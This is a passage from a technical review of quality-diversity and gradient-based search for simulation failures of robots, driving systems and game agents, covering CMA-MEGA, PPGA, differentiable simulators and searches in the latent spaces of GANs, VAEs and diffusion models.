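The user can choose λ independently of the number of parameters. Each simulation also returns the measures, so the same batch can be used to estimate each ∇mⱼ by replacing f with mⱼ in the formula. Extra measures therefore need no extra simulations, as with forward differences.

The formula estimates the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average of f over random perturbations of θ. Suppose a robot succeeds (f = 0) when a bottle is left of a line and fails (f = 1) when it is to the right. The exact derivative is zero on both sides. With σ = 1 centimetre, the smoothed objective has a slope of 0.24 per centimetre when the bottle is 1 centimetre from the line, but only 0.004 at 3 centimetres. The estimate can thus detect a jump about as far away as the perturbations reach.

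Small batches give a poor direction when n is large. If f is linear near θ and each of N perturbations runs with both signs, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

1/√(1 + (n − 1)/N).

With 50 pairs (100 simulations), this is 0.93 for nine parameters, 0.82 for 25 and 0.05 for 20,000. For such a function, forward differences would find the exact direction for 25 parameters with only 26 simulations. Random perturbations are therefore mainly useful in a scenario search when the scores jump or are noisy.

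### CMA-MEGA on walking robots

*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) uses estimated gradients in CMA-MEGA, which steps along learned combinations of the objective and measure gradients. The experiments search for neural networks that make simulated robots walk. The objective mainly rewards forward speed, and each measure is the share of time a foot touches the ground. The four tasks (QD Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker) have one to four measures. Each network has about 20,000 weights, and each archive has 1,024 or 1,296 cells.

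The first variant, CMA-MEGA (ES), estimates all gradients with an evolution strategy. It tests each perturbation with both signs and uses the ranks of the scores instead of the scores. Each iteration uses 100 evaluations to estimate the gradients and another 100 to evaluate the current policy and its candidates.

CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) takes the objective's gradient, ∇f, from TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. TD3 trains a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. Differentiating the critic with respect to the action, and the policy with respect to its weights, gives ∇f for any policy without new simulations.

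The critic works for the objective because the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards, each depending on one state and action. Tjanaka and colleagues did not use critics for the measures, because a foot's share of contact time depends on the whole episode. The second variant therefore still needs the batch of 100 perturbed policies to estimate the measure gradients.

They compared both variants with MAP-Elites and two hybrids. PGA-MAP-Elites creates half of its new policies by using a TD3 critic to take gradient steps from random elites, and the other half by line mutation. ME-ES estimates gradients with an evolution strategy, alternating between the gradient of the objective and that of novelty, which is the distance in measure space from earlier solutions. Each algorithm ran five times per task, with a million one-episode evaluations per run. The table gives the mean QD-score in millions,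 with objectives shifted to be non-negative.

| Algorithm | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA (ES) | 1.65 | 4.49 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | 1.48 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.44 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 1.67 | 4.76 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| ME-ES | 0.54 | 2.30 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| MAP-Elites | 1.42 | 4.18 | 1.84 | 0.45 |

Tjanaka and colleagues expected both variants to beat all the baselines, but neither did. The version with a critic never differed significantly from PGA-MAP-Elites, but its mean was lower on all four tasks, and the researchers think more runs would probably show a significant gap on two of them. On Hopper, it needed 400,000 evaluations to reach a score that PGA-MAP-Elites reached in 100,000. CMA-MEGA (ES) did significantly worse than PGA-MAP-Elites on Hopper and Walker, and on Hopper it also did worse than plain MAP-Elites.

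The tasks explain much of why these results differ from those on the benchmark functions, where CMA-MEGA won easily. Every algorithm except ME-ES filled at least 96% of the cells on every task, because a robot can produce any proportion of foot contact by standing still and tapping its feet. The remaining challenge was to make each elite walk faster. PGA-MAP-Elites took five million gradient steps on the objective per run, while the CMA-MEGA variants used 5,000 objective gradients. ME-ES was handicapped because it offered only one of every 200 evaluated policies to the archive.

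Failure search may be more like the benchmarks. MAP-Elites left many cells of the joystick archive empty, so part of the difficulty was still reaching new measure values.

The study also shows that relying on a single noisy evaluation of each policy can inflate the scores in an archive. The best Hopper policy from MAP-Elites had an excellent recorded score of 2,648, but on replay it hopped a few steps and fell over. Over ten new episodes, the average MAP-Elites elite on Hopper scored 509 points below its recorded value, compared with 187 for CMA-MEGA (ES).

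### PPGA: policy gradients for the measures too

*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) introduces PPGA, which avoids the problem with the measures by replacing each one with a proxy that depends on a single state, such as 1 if the foot is on the ground at that moment and 0 otherwise. The proxy can serve as a reward, and it only has to rise and fall with the real measure, which the archive still records.

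PPGA builds on CMA-MAEGA, the version of CMA-MEGA with gradual acceptance thresholds. One iteration runs as follows.

1. Make one copy of the current policy for the objective and one for each measure.
2. Train each copy briefly on its own reward with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The change in the weights of each copy serves as its gradient.
3. Combine the gradients with random coefficients, as in CMA-MEGA, and offer the resulting policies to the archive.
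4. Update the distribution of coefficients from the archive improvements.
5. Train the current policy with PPO on a weighted sum of all the rewards, with the mean coefficients as weights.

The last step replaces CMA-MEGA's single move along a combined gradient with many small ones. Batra and colleagues also replaced CMA-ES with a related algorithm, xNES, because the CMA-ES step size kept diverging. They suspect the cause was its step-size rule, which assumes fairly stable scores, but the rewards were noisy and the archive was always changing.

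On a simulated humanoid, PPGA achieved a best reward and QD-score more than four times those of the other quality-diversity methods. Removing the estimated measure gradients reduced coverage from 98.7% to 32.1% but hardly changed the best reward.

PPGA also had the highest QD-score on the three other tasks, but some of this lead came from noise. When Batra and colleagues ran every elite 50 more times, PPGA still had the best single policy on all four tasks but led in QD-score on only two. PPGA also needs a lot of simulation, since each iteration tests 300 policies for ten episodes each, in addition to the training runs. At the joystick study's 12 seconds of computing per scenario, those 3,000 episodes would take ten hours.

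### What carries over to scenarios

Both studies searched for controllers, which choose an action at each of up to 1,000 time steps. A policy gradient can credit each of those actions with the rewards that follow it. But a scenario's parameters usually stay fixed from the start of the run, so each run yields a single score for the whole set of parameters.

A policy gradient then has no extra information to use. Treat a Gaussian with mean μ and step size σ as a policy that acts once, by choosing θ. Its gradient is

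∇E[f(θ)] = E[f(θ)·(θ − μ)]/σ² = E[f(μ + σε)·ε]/σ,

which is the quantity the evolution-strategy formula estimates. A critic for this one-step problem would have to predict the score from the scenario parameters, which is the job of a surrogate model.

The shared batch of perturbations does carry over, and it requires few extra simulations when n is small. On the joystick task, an iteration of CMA-MEGA with 36 candidates would need 46 simulations with forward differences, compared with 37 if gradients required no extra simulations. The 10,000 evaluations would then allow 217 iterations instead of 270.

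Flat scores, such as those of timeouts, remain a problem, and using ranks makes it worse. When every score ties, the ranks reflect only the order in which the program happened to sort the runs, and CMA-MEGA then normalises this noise into a full-length step. Estimating one gradient by forward differences in Q-DEG would use 104 of the 3,200 rollouts, and a small parameter change would usually leave the coarse failure rate unchanged or move it by chance.

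Scenarios with another agent who acts throughout the run are an exception. A tester could search over the weights of a controller for a simulated person or driver, treat the system under test as part of the environment, and use policy gradients. In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) used a simpler set-up to test self-driving software as a black box. They fixed the other vehicles' accelerations and changes of curvature in advance for the whole run, and tried evolution-strategy gradients, Bayesian optimisation, genetic algorithms and random search. They did use estimated gradients to search for failures, but they looked for the worst behaviour in each traffic scene and kept no archive.

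### Failure search with a differentiable simulator

A differentiable simulator can compute the gradient of one score with the computation of a few simulations, regardless of the number of parameters. It usually works backwards through the run, so it has to store or recompute the intermediate states.

Several failure searches use such gradients. *RADIUM*, by Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), draws environments φ from a distribution that favours both likely and severe failures:

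p(φ) ∝ p₀(φ)·exp(−[J* − J(φ)]₊).

Here p₀ is the prior probability of an environment, J is its cost to the system under test, and J* is the cost threshold for failure. The bracketed term is a smoothed version of max(0, J* − J), the amount by which the cost falls short of that threshold. The sampler moves along the gradient of log p, adds noise, and accepts or rejects the result so that the samples follow the distribution p. Variety comes from the random sampling, without an archive or chosen measures, and the prior makes implausible environments rare in the sample.

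With the gradient set to zero, this sampler becomes an ordinary random walk, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the gradients. Dawson and colleagues report that gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half and led to solutions with up to ten times lower cost. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) found that gradient-based sampling converged more than twice as fast where a differentiable simulator was possible. Each iteration takes more computation with gradients, so the time saved is smaller than these figures suggest.

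### Correct gradients that mislead

Even a correct gradient can be a poor guide, as Shu and colleagues show with a simulated chain of point masses joined by springs.

Long runs amplify rounding errors. When the same gradient was computed along runs in single and double precision, the cosine between the two results fell to 0.79 after 80 time steps and 0.48 after 320. The objective differed by at most about two parts in ten thousand, so checking it alone would miss the disagreement between the gradients.

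Repeated impacts spread the gradients out. When the chain bounced between two walls, the spread of gradients across launches that differed by a millionth grew seventy-fold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With a single wall, the chain bounced once and the spread stayed roughly constant. An agent that handles objects for a long time is more like the two-wall case.

If the objective is the energy of the contact, every launch that misses the wall has a gradient of zero. A tester who scores only collisions would have the same problem whenever the robot passes the obstacle safely. Scoring the smallest distance to the obstacle would instead give the search a gradient to follow.

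Many simulators also stop solving the equations of motion before the solution has converged, but return a gradient that is valid only for a converged solution. For a stiff chain, this gradient was nearly at right angles to the true one. When the same unconverged solver had produced the optimisation target, the wrong gradient did clearly worse only at the lowest solver setting. When the target came from a converged solver, it did worse in all 40 trials at the three lowest settings.

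Simulator gradients can be useless when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot drops a pot in 30% of runs, and moving the stove slightly raises this to 40%. Each run scores 0 or 1, so the score's derivative is zero almost everywhere, and averaging the derivatives over a thousand runs still gives zero. An evolution strategy compares the scores themselves and can detect the rising failure rate. Shu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which derivative-free methods beat correct simulator gradients on chaotic problems and on stiff or discontinuous contact. They advise testers to compare the variance of both kinds of estimate on the task itself, because the presence of contact alone doesn't determine which is better.

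### Gradients together with an archive

No published failure search appears to combine the gradients of a full physics simulator with a diversity archive. Nikolaidis ran CMA-MAEGA on joystick failures, but took the gradients from a learned surrogate.

The closest example comes from self-driving cars. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) search for the acceleration and steering of one hostile vehicle at every time step. They compute gradients through a simple formula for vehicle motion and a copy of the tested planner's decision network, which receives the true positions of all road users instead of camera images. This avoids the renderer, which needs about 1.4 GPU-hours for a 5.4-second clip. They justify skipping it by reporting that in about 96% of the planners' collisions, the planner had detected the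 other vehicle.

The archive is a 5 by 5 MAP-Elites grid. Its measures are the angle of approach and the time gap at contact, and each cell keeps the attack that comes closest to the tested car. Each traffic scene gets up to 60 optimisations of 40 gradient steps. The gradient steps optimise only a collision objective, so the method does not use the measure gradients that gave CMA-MEGA its advantage on the benchmarks.

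Generating 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours of search. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would have taken 4,300 GPU-hours, because it would have to render every candidate. Most of the difference comes from skipping the renderer, and a gradient-free search on the same copy of the planner could skip it too. They keep only the closest attack from each grid, so the final variety depends heavily on having many different traffic scenes. After each of the two planners was fine-tuned on its own 50 scenes, collision rates in a separate simulator fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other.

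## Searching the latent space of a generative model

The joystick and robot-model tests search over parameters listed by hand, such as bottle coordinates and camera angles. A whole kitchen or game level has too many parts to list this way, and changing the parts independently mostly produces nonsense. The search can instead use a generative model, a neural network that learns from examples and then turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into a new example of the same kind. The search changes z, and the network generates the corresponding kitchen or level.

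### From 32 numbers to a game level

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a latent vector, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, into an output such as an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated outputs from real examples, while the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the user keeps only the generator.

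A scene from the game *Super Mario Bros.* with 16 rows, 56 columns and 17 tile types has about 10¹¹⁰² possible layouts, nearly all of them meaningless clutter. Encoding the scene with one number for each combination of position and tile type takes 15,232 numbers, so a full covariance matrix for CMA-ES would have about 116 million distinct entries. For a latent vector of 32 numbers, the matrix has 528. The latent vector is also continuous, so CMA-ES can change it in small steps, which isn't possible with discrete tile types such as pipes and coins.

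Small steps in latent space are only useful if they lead to similar levels. Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* by adding random noise of up to ±0.3 to the numbers of one latent vector. The resulting levels differed but still resembled the original, although the generator sometimes drew broken pipes. They had trained the generator on a single level, cut into 173 overlapping windows of 28 by 14 tiles.

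Volz and colleagues then ran CMA-ES on the latent vector, a method known as latent variable evolution. It was first used to search for a generated fingerprint that matched as many people as possible, which amounts to looking for failures of fingerprint matching. Volz and colleagues searched for single levels with specified properties, using up to 1,000 evaluations per run. When the goal was a certain share of ground tiles, the search came close to every target they tried except 20%.

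A second objective depended on how an A* agent played the level. A* is a planning algorithm that looks ahead through possible moves for the cheapest path to a goal, and this agent had won a 2009 Mario competition. If p is the share of the level that the agent completes, the search minimised

F = −p if p < 1, and F = −p − (number of jumps) if p = 1.

The best levels therefore require many jumps but can still be finished. The search found such levels, but it still produced poor candidates late in the runs. Volz and colleagues suspect that levels with many jumps lie close to unplayable ones in the latent space. A tester who wants hard but possible scenarios would likewise have to search close to impossible ones.

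### Latent space illumination

Each run of latent variable evolution pursues one objective and returns one level. A designer who wants levels of every difficulty would have to write a new objective for each and run the search again. Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, instead ran quality-diversity algorithms over the latent vector, which they call latent space illumination. The latent vector takes the place of the scenario parameters θ. New measures require a new search, but the generator stays the same. (The StyleGAN face searches in the gradient benchmarks were also of this kind.)

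Their generator learned from 15 levels of the original game and takes a latent vector of 32 numbers. In one archive, the measures are the number of enemies and the number of "sky tiles", which are objects such as blocks and coins above a certain height. The following steps show how CMA-ME handles one latent vector, using made-up values.

1. An emitter draws z from its Gaussian.
2. The generator turns z into a score for every tile type at every position. The program picks the highest-scoring type at each position and crops the result to 16 by 56 tiles.
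3. The A* agent plays the scene and gets 80% of the way across, so f = 0.8.
4. The program counts 40 sky tiles and 6 enemies, so m = (40, 6).
5. The archive compares z with the elite of the cell for (40, 6). If that elite scored 0.5, z replaces it, and the improvement is 0.3.
6. After 37 such vectors, the emitter ranks them with the two-stage rule and updates its Gaussian. If the top-ranked vectors tend to combine a high third number with a low tenth, later samples will too.

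The objective rewards the agent for getting further, so this search looks for playable scenes rather than failures. Simply reversing the objective would reward scenes that no agent could finish.

### What the Mario search found

Fontaine and colleagues used three sets of measures, each with its own archive. The archive for sky tiles and enemies has 151 by 26 cells. The second has 256 cells, one for each combination of eight yes-or-no facts about how the agent played: whether it jumped, jumped high, jumped far, stomped on an enemy, killed one with a shell, saw one fall to its death, collected a mushroom or collected a coin. The third has 60 by 60 cells and sorts scenes by how much they differ from each of two human-designed scenes. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two scenes' tile patterns, which is zero when every small pattern of tiles is equally common in both.

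They compared five algorithms, running each 20 times per archive with 10,000 evaluations per run. A run took about seven hours, or 2.5 seconds per evaluation. The table gives coverage and then QD-score.

| Algorithm | Sky tiles and enemies | Agent's actions | Difference from two scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 11.1%; 385.1 | 8.9%; 20.2 | 12.5%; 331.5 |
| CMA-ES | 8.0%; 308.6 | 8.3%; 19.8 | 7.5%; 210.6 |
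| MAP-Elites | 19.4%; 692.5 | 8.8%; 20.4 | 15.5%; 485.6 |
| MAP-Elites with line mutation | 18.9%; 682.7 | 8.2%; 18.9 | 15.4%; 488.0 |
| CMA-ME | 21.5%; 776.8 | 9.4%; 21.6 | 17.4%; 551.3 |

Random search draws z from the distribution used in training, so its scenes mostly resemble the training levels and cover a small part of the archive. Line mutation did not help because the elites did not lie close together in the latent space.

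CMA-ME ranked first throughout, but its QD-score was only 12% to 14% above that of MAP-Elites on the first and third archives. One likely reason is that each of the five emitters had only about 2,000 evaluations, including restarts, while CMA-ES at standard settings needs about 2,200 to replace most of a covariance matrix for 32 parameters. The objective is also capped at 1. In the sky-tile archive, the agent finished 76% of CMA-ME's elites, so those cells could not improve further.

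On the agent's actions, all the algorithms did about as badly as random search. Of the archive's 256 cells, 96 are impossible to fill because a high or long jump also counts as a jump. Much of the remaining shortfall comes from the agent, which runs to the right as fast as it can and avoids anything that would slow it down. When it played the human-made training levels, it filled only 20 cells and never collected a coin or a mushroom. Measures that depend on the system under test can only vary as much as its behaviour does, however varied the scenes are.

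The sky-tile measure has the opposite weakness, because a scene can look extreme in the archive and still be ordinary to play. In one scene full of high tiles, the agent finished without reaching most of them.

To check whether people notice the variety, Fontaine and colleagues showed 91 participants videos of an agent playing ten scenes from the sky-tile archive. The participants rated how hard each scene would be for a human, from 1 to 7. Ratings rose much more with sky tiles (regression coefficient 4.35) than with enemies (0.94), with both measures scaled from 0 to 1. The agent ignored most enemies, and most participants named the frequency and length of jumps as the main factor. The evidence for enemies is also weaker than the paper suggests, since a test statistic of 2.48 gives a p-value of about 0.013, not the printed 0.001. In a second study, 86 participants found scenes less similar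 to the two human-designed ones as the measured divergence grew.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has a network that turns latent vectors into outputs, the decoder, but it learns together with an encoder that does the reverse. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q(z|x) is the distribution of latent vectors that the encoder assigns to example x. The second term pulls these distributions towards a standard normal, so that they overlap and the vectors between two examples usually decode to something sensible. A tester could also use the encoder to turn a recorded scenario into a latent vector and start the search there.

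In *Controllable Level Blending between Games using Variational Autoencoders*, Sarkar, Yang and Cooper (2020) trained a VAE on levels from *Super Mario Bros.* and *Kid Icarus* and evolved latent vectors for level segments that mix the two games. In *Generating and Blending Game Levels via Quality-Diversity in the Latent Space*, Sarkar and Cooper (2021) then used MAP-Elites on VAEs for five games and on a blend of three. Each latent vector has 32 numbers, and each run produced 100,000 children by mixing the numbers in two elites' vectors and mutating the result.

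Coverage depended heavily on the measures. For *Castlevania*, the search filled 11% of an archive based on how dense and how uneven the segments were, but 81% of one that recorded which of seven game elements were present. In the blend, at least 99.6% of the elites in every archive were fully playable, partly because a segment had to be playable for only one of three agents, each tuned to a different game. The experiment had one run per setting and no competing algorithm, so it does not show whether a VAE is easier to search than a GAN.

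VAEs trained on driving data also have some structure that a search could use. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), clustering separated different collision states better in the latent space (purity 0.99) than in the raw data (0.58). Purity is the share of items that belong to their cluster's main category. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the distribution of one latent dimension came to match that of the vehicles' forward speed, although the model wasn't trained to do this.

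### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models have since become a leading way to generate images and complex scenes. Training adds Gaussian noise to real examples and teaches a network to remove it. To generate an output, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Flow models learn a velocity for every point between noise and data, and generate an output by following these velocities from a noise sample. If no fresh noise is added during generation, the starting noise determines the output and can serve as the latent vector.

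The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists diffusion models that produce road layouts, traffic scenes and vehicle trajectories for tests. Nikolaidis expects that searching the latent spaces of such models will make scenarios more realistic. A tester can also train the model on failures and skip the search afterwards. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model generated sensor noise that made a vehicle crash in up to 21.34% of samples. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian to its best samples, found no failures in one of the four traffic scenarios.

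The main obstacle to a latent search is the size of the latent space. The Mario generator was convenient to search because its latent vector was small, but SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, starts a 512 by 512 image from noise with 16,384 numbers.

*Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a mutation that moves the noise in one of the three directions to which the network's internal activations are most sensitive. The most sensitive direction is the unit vector v that maximises ‖Jv‖, where J is the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to the noise. In models with many denoising steps, the mutation is applied partway through generation, where it affects the content more, and the steps are then run backwards to recover the matching starting noise. On SDXL-Turbo, the search also changes the numerical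 representation of the text prompt.

The objective is how well the image matches the prompt according to CLIP. The measures are 768 numbers from DreamSim, a model trained to imitate human judgements of similarity. A grid doesn't work with so many measures, so the archive keeps 64 images without cells. It scores each image by its average distance to its nearest neighbours among the images with higher objectives. Very unusual images can survive even if they don't match the prompt, such as a live turkey for a prompt about a roast one, so the search discards images below a minimum objective.

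Janmohamed and colleagues tested five other search frameworks and seven other ways of producing new images. They used 36 prompts on SDXL-Turbo, with 2,000 images per prompt, and 12 prompts on FLUX.1 [dev], a larger flow model, with 400 images per prompt. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the generated images with real ones and is lower when the generated images are both realistic and varied. For SDXL-Turbo, it also gives the average number of images kept.

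| Method | FID, SDXL-Turbo | FID, FLUX.1 | Images kept, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive directions | 81.9 | 137.6 | 62.7 |
| Line mutation | 91.5 | 146.7 | 58.7 |
| Gaussian mutation | 93.3 | 144.1 | 58.7 |
| Random seeds | 100.1 | 180.0 | 58.2 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 145.1 | 196.7 | 61.4 |
| CMA-MAE | not computed | not computed | 8.3 |

The new mutation had the lowest FID on both models. However, Gaussian mutation already achieved most of the gain over random seeds on FLUX.1, so the archive contributed more than the special directions. Methods that maximised only the objective produced much less variety. On SDXL-Turbo, the average distance between images was 0.20 for diagonal CMA-ES and 0.47 for the new method.

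CMA-MAE kept too few images to compute an FID, and many of them were corrupted or did not match the prompt. For example, a prompt for a glass of orange juice produced dogs. The comparison is a poor test of CMA-MAE for scenario search because it divided a 768-dimensional measure space into 64 cells, and the algorithm also performs poorly with ten measures on simple test functions. It might do much better with two or three measures chosen by a tester.

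None of these images was used to test an agent. In a failure search, the objective would have to be the agent's failure, and matching the prompt could only be a minimum requirement. Each evaluation would involve running a simulation as well as generating the scene.

### A latent space of behaviours

A generative model can also produce behaviour. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* searches the latent space of a pretrained control network that takes the current state s and a latent vector z and returns an action. Pretraining uses recorded movement without rewards and learns features φ(s) of each state. Each z defines a reward r(s) = φ(s)·z that the resulting behaviour should maximise, so changing z changes the simulated robot's objective while the network's weights stay fixed.

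In one version, CMA-ME proposes vectors of 50 numbers, rescales them to the magnitude used in training, and runs one episode for each. The archive has 50 by 50 cells, and each search is limited to 200,000 episodes. The table compares the QD-score of this version with that of CMA-ME searching directly over the roughly 20,000 weights of an ordinary control network.

| Task | CMA-ME on weights | CMA-ME on latent vectors |
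|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, forwards | 14,177 | 15,986 |
| Two-legged robot, backwards | 14,580 | 13,673 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, saving energy | 6 | 3,657 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, reaching the centre | 0 | 552 |
| Robot arm moving a cube, saving energy | 4 | 5,368 |

The latent search has little or no advantage on easy walking tasks and does worse on some of them. It does much better in the maze and with the cube, where random changes to the weights almost never produce useful behaviour. A small search space alone does not explain this, because DDE-Elites, which learns a latent space of the same size from the weights of its own elites, reached a normalised QD-score of 0.09 with the cube, compared with 0.58 for plain MAP-Elites in the behavioural space.

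The latent space also offers a cheap substitute for policy gradients. Given recorded states and their rewards, linear regression finds the vector z* whose reward function fits them best. Some of the new candidates then take a small step towards it,

z′ = 0.98·z + 0.02·z*,

before rescaling. This worked about as well as policy gradients in the same latent space, without having to train a critic.

The same kind of model could control the other people, robots or vehicles in a test. The scenario parameters would then be the layout of the scene plus one latent vector per agent, and the objective would be how badly the system under test performs. Each agent would choose its actions from the current state, so it could react to the robot, unlike the simulated joystick user, which followed waypoints fixed in advance. This use is an inference from the results above, because the experiments searched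 for good controllers and did not test another system. Nikolaidis proposes a similar approach for simulated people, which would learn compact representations of human states and actions and search them with quality-diversity algorithms.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) uses a learned traffic model in which a latent vector describes a vehicle's behaviour. A rule-based planner had collisions in 27.4% of the scenarios optimised against it, compared with 1.2% of the regular scenarios. The search aimed for collisions and did not fill an archive.

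Choosing training data would be difficult. In the maze, the latent search did best when the model had learned from random exploration, and it got steadily worse as expert runs replaced the random ones, because experts follow only a few efficient paths. A tester who wants believable people would need recordings of people, who also repeat a limited set of habits. The model also learns the effects of its actions in one particular environment, so if the system under test is part of that environment, a new version of the system may require new training.

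## What a generative model keeps realistic and what it hides

"Realistic" can mean three things. A scenario is valid if the simulator can run it and nothing in it contradicts physics or the task. It is plausible if it resembles recorded examples, and probable if it happens often. A kitchen with a pot inside a wall is invalid, and one with forty pots stacked on the stove is valid but implausible. A full pot that someone forgets to empty is plausible but improbable. Testers want valid and plausible scenarios, but they can't require them to be probable, because many serious accidents are rare.

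A generative model mainly helps keep scenes plausible, because a search over its latent vectors starts among scenes that resemble the training examples. The scenes can still be invalid, like the generated Mario levels with broken pipes. The archive also doesn't show how probable a failure is, because the search selects latent vectors by score, regardless of how often such scenes occur.

### How a search drifts away from the training data

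During training, a generator typically receives a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The square of each number averages 1, so the squared length of the vector averages d and its length is close to √d. *Diamond in the rough* (2021) shows that the variance of the length approaches 1/2 as d grows. For d = 512, nearly all training vectors therefore have lengths between 20.5 and 24.7.

This may seem odd, since the normal density is highest at zero. But the volume at distance r from zero grows as r^(d−1), so the probability of a length r is proportional to

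r^(d−1)·exp(−r²/2),

which peaks at √(d − 1). There is almost no volume near zero, so almost no training vectors lie there.

Ordinary search steps change the latent vector's length. Gaussian mutation with σ = 0.1 adds 0.01·d to the squared length on average, so a hundred accepted mutations would double the squared length if selection ignored length. With d = 512, the length would grow from 22.6 to 32, about 13 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging two independent vectors, as line mutation sometimes does, shortens the length to 16. Training does not teach the generator to produce sensible scenes at either length. Failure search may even favour such vectors, because an agent is likely to fail in a garbled scene.

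Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe this drift in an appendix to the CMA-MAE paper. In their StyleGAN face searches, all the gradient-free algorithms eventually left the training distribution and produced archives of poor images. CMA-MAE stayed within the distribution longer, which they attribute to its low archive learning rate. CLIP, the model that scored how well a face matched a text, could give high scores to images outside the distribution, so a search can score well on the benchmark while producing poor images.

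The measures made the problem worse because they were also CLIP scores. To fill the archive, the search had to find faces that matched "A small child" badly as well as faces that matched it well, and an unrealistic image matches badly. For the later StyleGAN2 experiment, Fontaine and Nikolaidis subtracted the score for an elderly person from the score for a child, so that low values indicated an elderly person and high values a child. The earlier StyleGAN coverage figures can be used to compare optimisers, but they are weak evidence that latent search produces realistic results.

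### Restarts, penalties and the sphere

The simplest remedy is to restart each emitter after a fixed number of iterations. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a limit of 50 for their displayed StyleGAN images. Restarting limits how far an emitter can drift, but each restart begins from a random elite, which may already lie outside the distribution. Frequent restarts also leave gradual acceptance thresholds less time to take effect. Fontaine and Nikolaidis say this is why CMA-MAEGA, which uses such thresholds, did no better than CMA-MEGA on StyleGAN.

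A tester can instead subtract a penalty for unlikely latent vectors from the objective. *PULSE* (2020) points out that the obvious penalty, the negative logarithm of the normal density (‖z‖²/2 plus a constant), pulls vectors towards zero, away from the shell where most of the probability lies. In the StyleGAN2 experiment, Fontaine and Nikolaidis penalised only vectors outside a ball estimated from 10,000 samples. This prevented drift with fewer restarts and let the gradient-based algorithms take larger steps.

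MAP-Elites drifted anyway. It covered 4.5% of the cells, but its QD-score was −937 per cell, or about −21,000 per elite. MAP-Elites with line mutation averaged about −2,700 per elite, compared with 62 for CMA-MAEGA. A penalised image can still fill an empty cell, so these images would count as successes if coverage were the only measure.

The third remedy rescales every candidate to the typical length:

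z′ = √d·z/‖z‖.

*PULSE* searches on this sphere, and *P-Flow* (2026) still uses the same projection instead of a penalty, which leaves no penalty weight to tune. However, the projection may keep the search from reaching the closest reconstruction of a given image, as *Reconstructing Interpretable Features in Computational Super-Resolution microscopy via Regularized Latent Search* (2024) notes. This restriction matters more in small latent spaces. In the Mario generator's 32-dimensional latent space, about 95% of training vectors have lengths between 4.2 and 7.0, but the sphere allows only a length of 5.7.

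A latent vector can have the right length and still produce an unrealistic sample. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) gave a diffusion model and a flow model a vector of the most likely length whose entries were all equal. Both models failed to generate a proper image, although random vectors rescaled to the same length worked. The zero vector also failed, even though it has a higher density than any realistic sample. Bodin and colleagues recommend statistical tests that compare a vector's entries with the normal distribution.

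They also propose a safer way to combine K randomly drawn vectors x₁, …, x_K:

z = (w₁x₁ + … + w_K x_K) / √(w₁² + … + w_K²).

For any weights chosen in advance, z has the same normal distribution as the original vectors. *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (2025) shows that weight vectors of length 1 are enough to describe all these combinations. An emitter could then search over a few weights instead of thousands of latent numbers. As long as K is much smaller than d, the weights it selects should still give fairly typical vectors, even though they weren't chosen in advance. But the search can't reach anything outside the slice spanned by the K vectors, so a tester would have to draw new ones regularly.

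### A full archive that misses a real failure

Even a search that never drifts can only find what the generator can produce. Suppose we train the generator on 10,000 scans of tidy kitchens, all with the dishwasher shut. The archive sorts kitchens by the distance between stove and sink and by the number of objects on the worktop, with each measure split into ten intervals. The search fills all 100 cells.

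In a real home, the robot swings a pot of boiling water into the open dishwasher door, a failure that would score 10. The stove is 2.5 metres from the sink and four objects stand on the worktop. The cell for these values already holds a kitchen in which the robot is only slow, with a score of 6. The real failure would replace it, but no latent vector decodes to an open dishwasher, so the search never generates one, even with more simulations or smaller cells.

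Adding examples of something to the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will generate it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used an image-labelling network to compare the objects in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. A generator of church scenes produced too few people, cars and fences, although the training photographs contained them. It left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, so the images still looked good.

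*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes one suspected cause. Training can penalise a generator heavily for producing unlikely images but only mildly for neglecting likely ones. The generator's outputs can then be plausible (high precision) but cover little of the data (low recall). Checking generated scenes for realism measures only precision.

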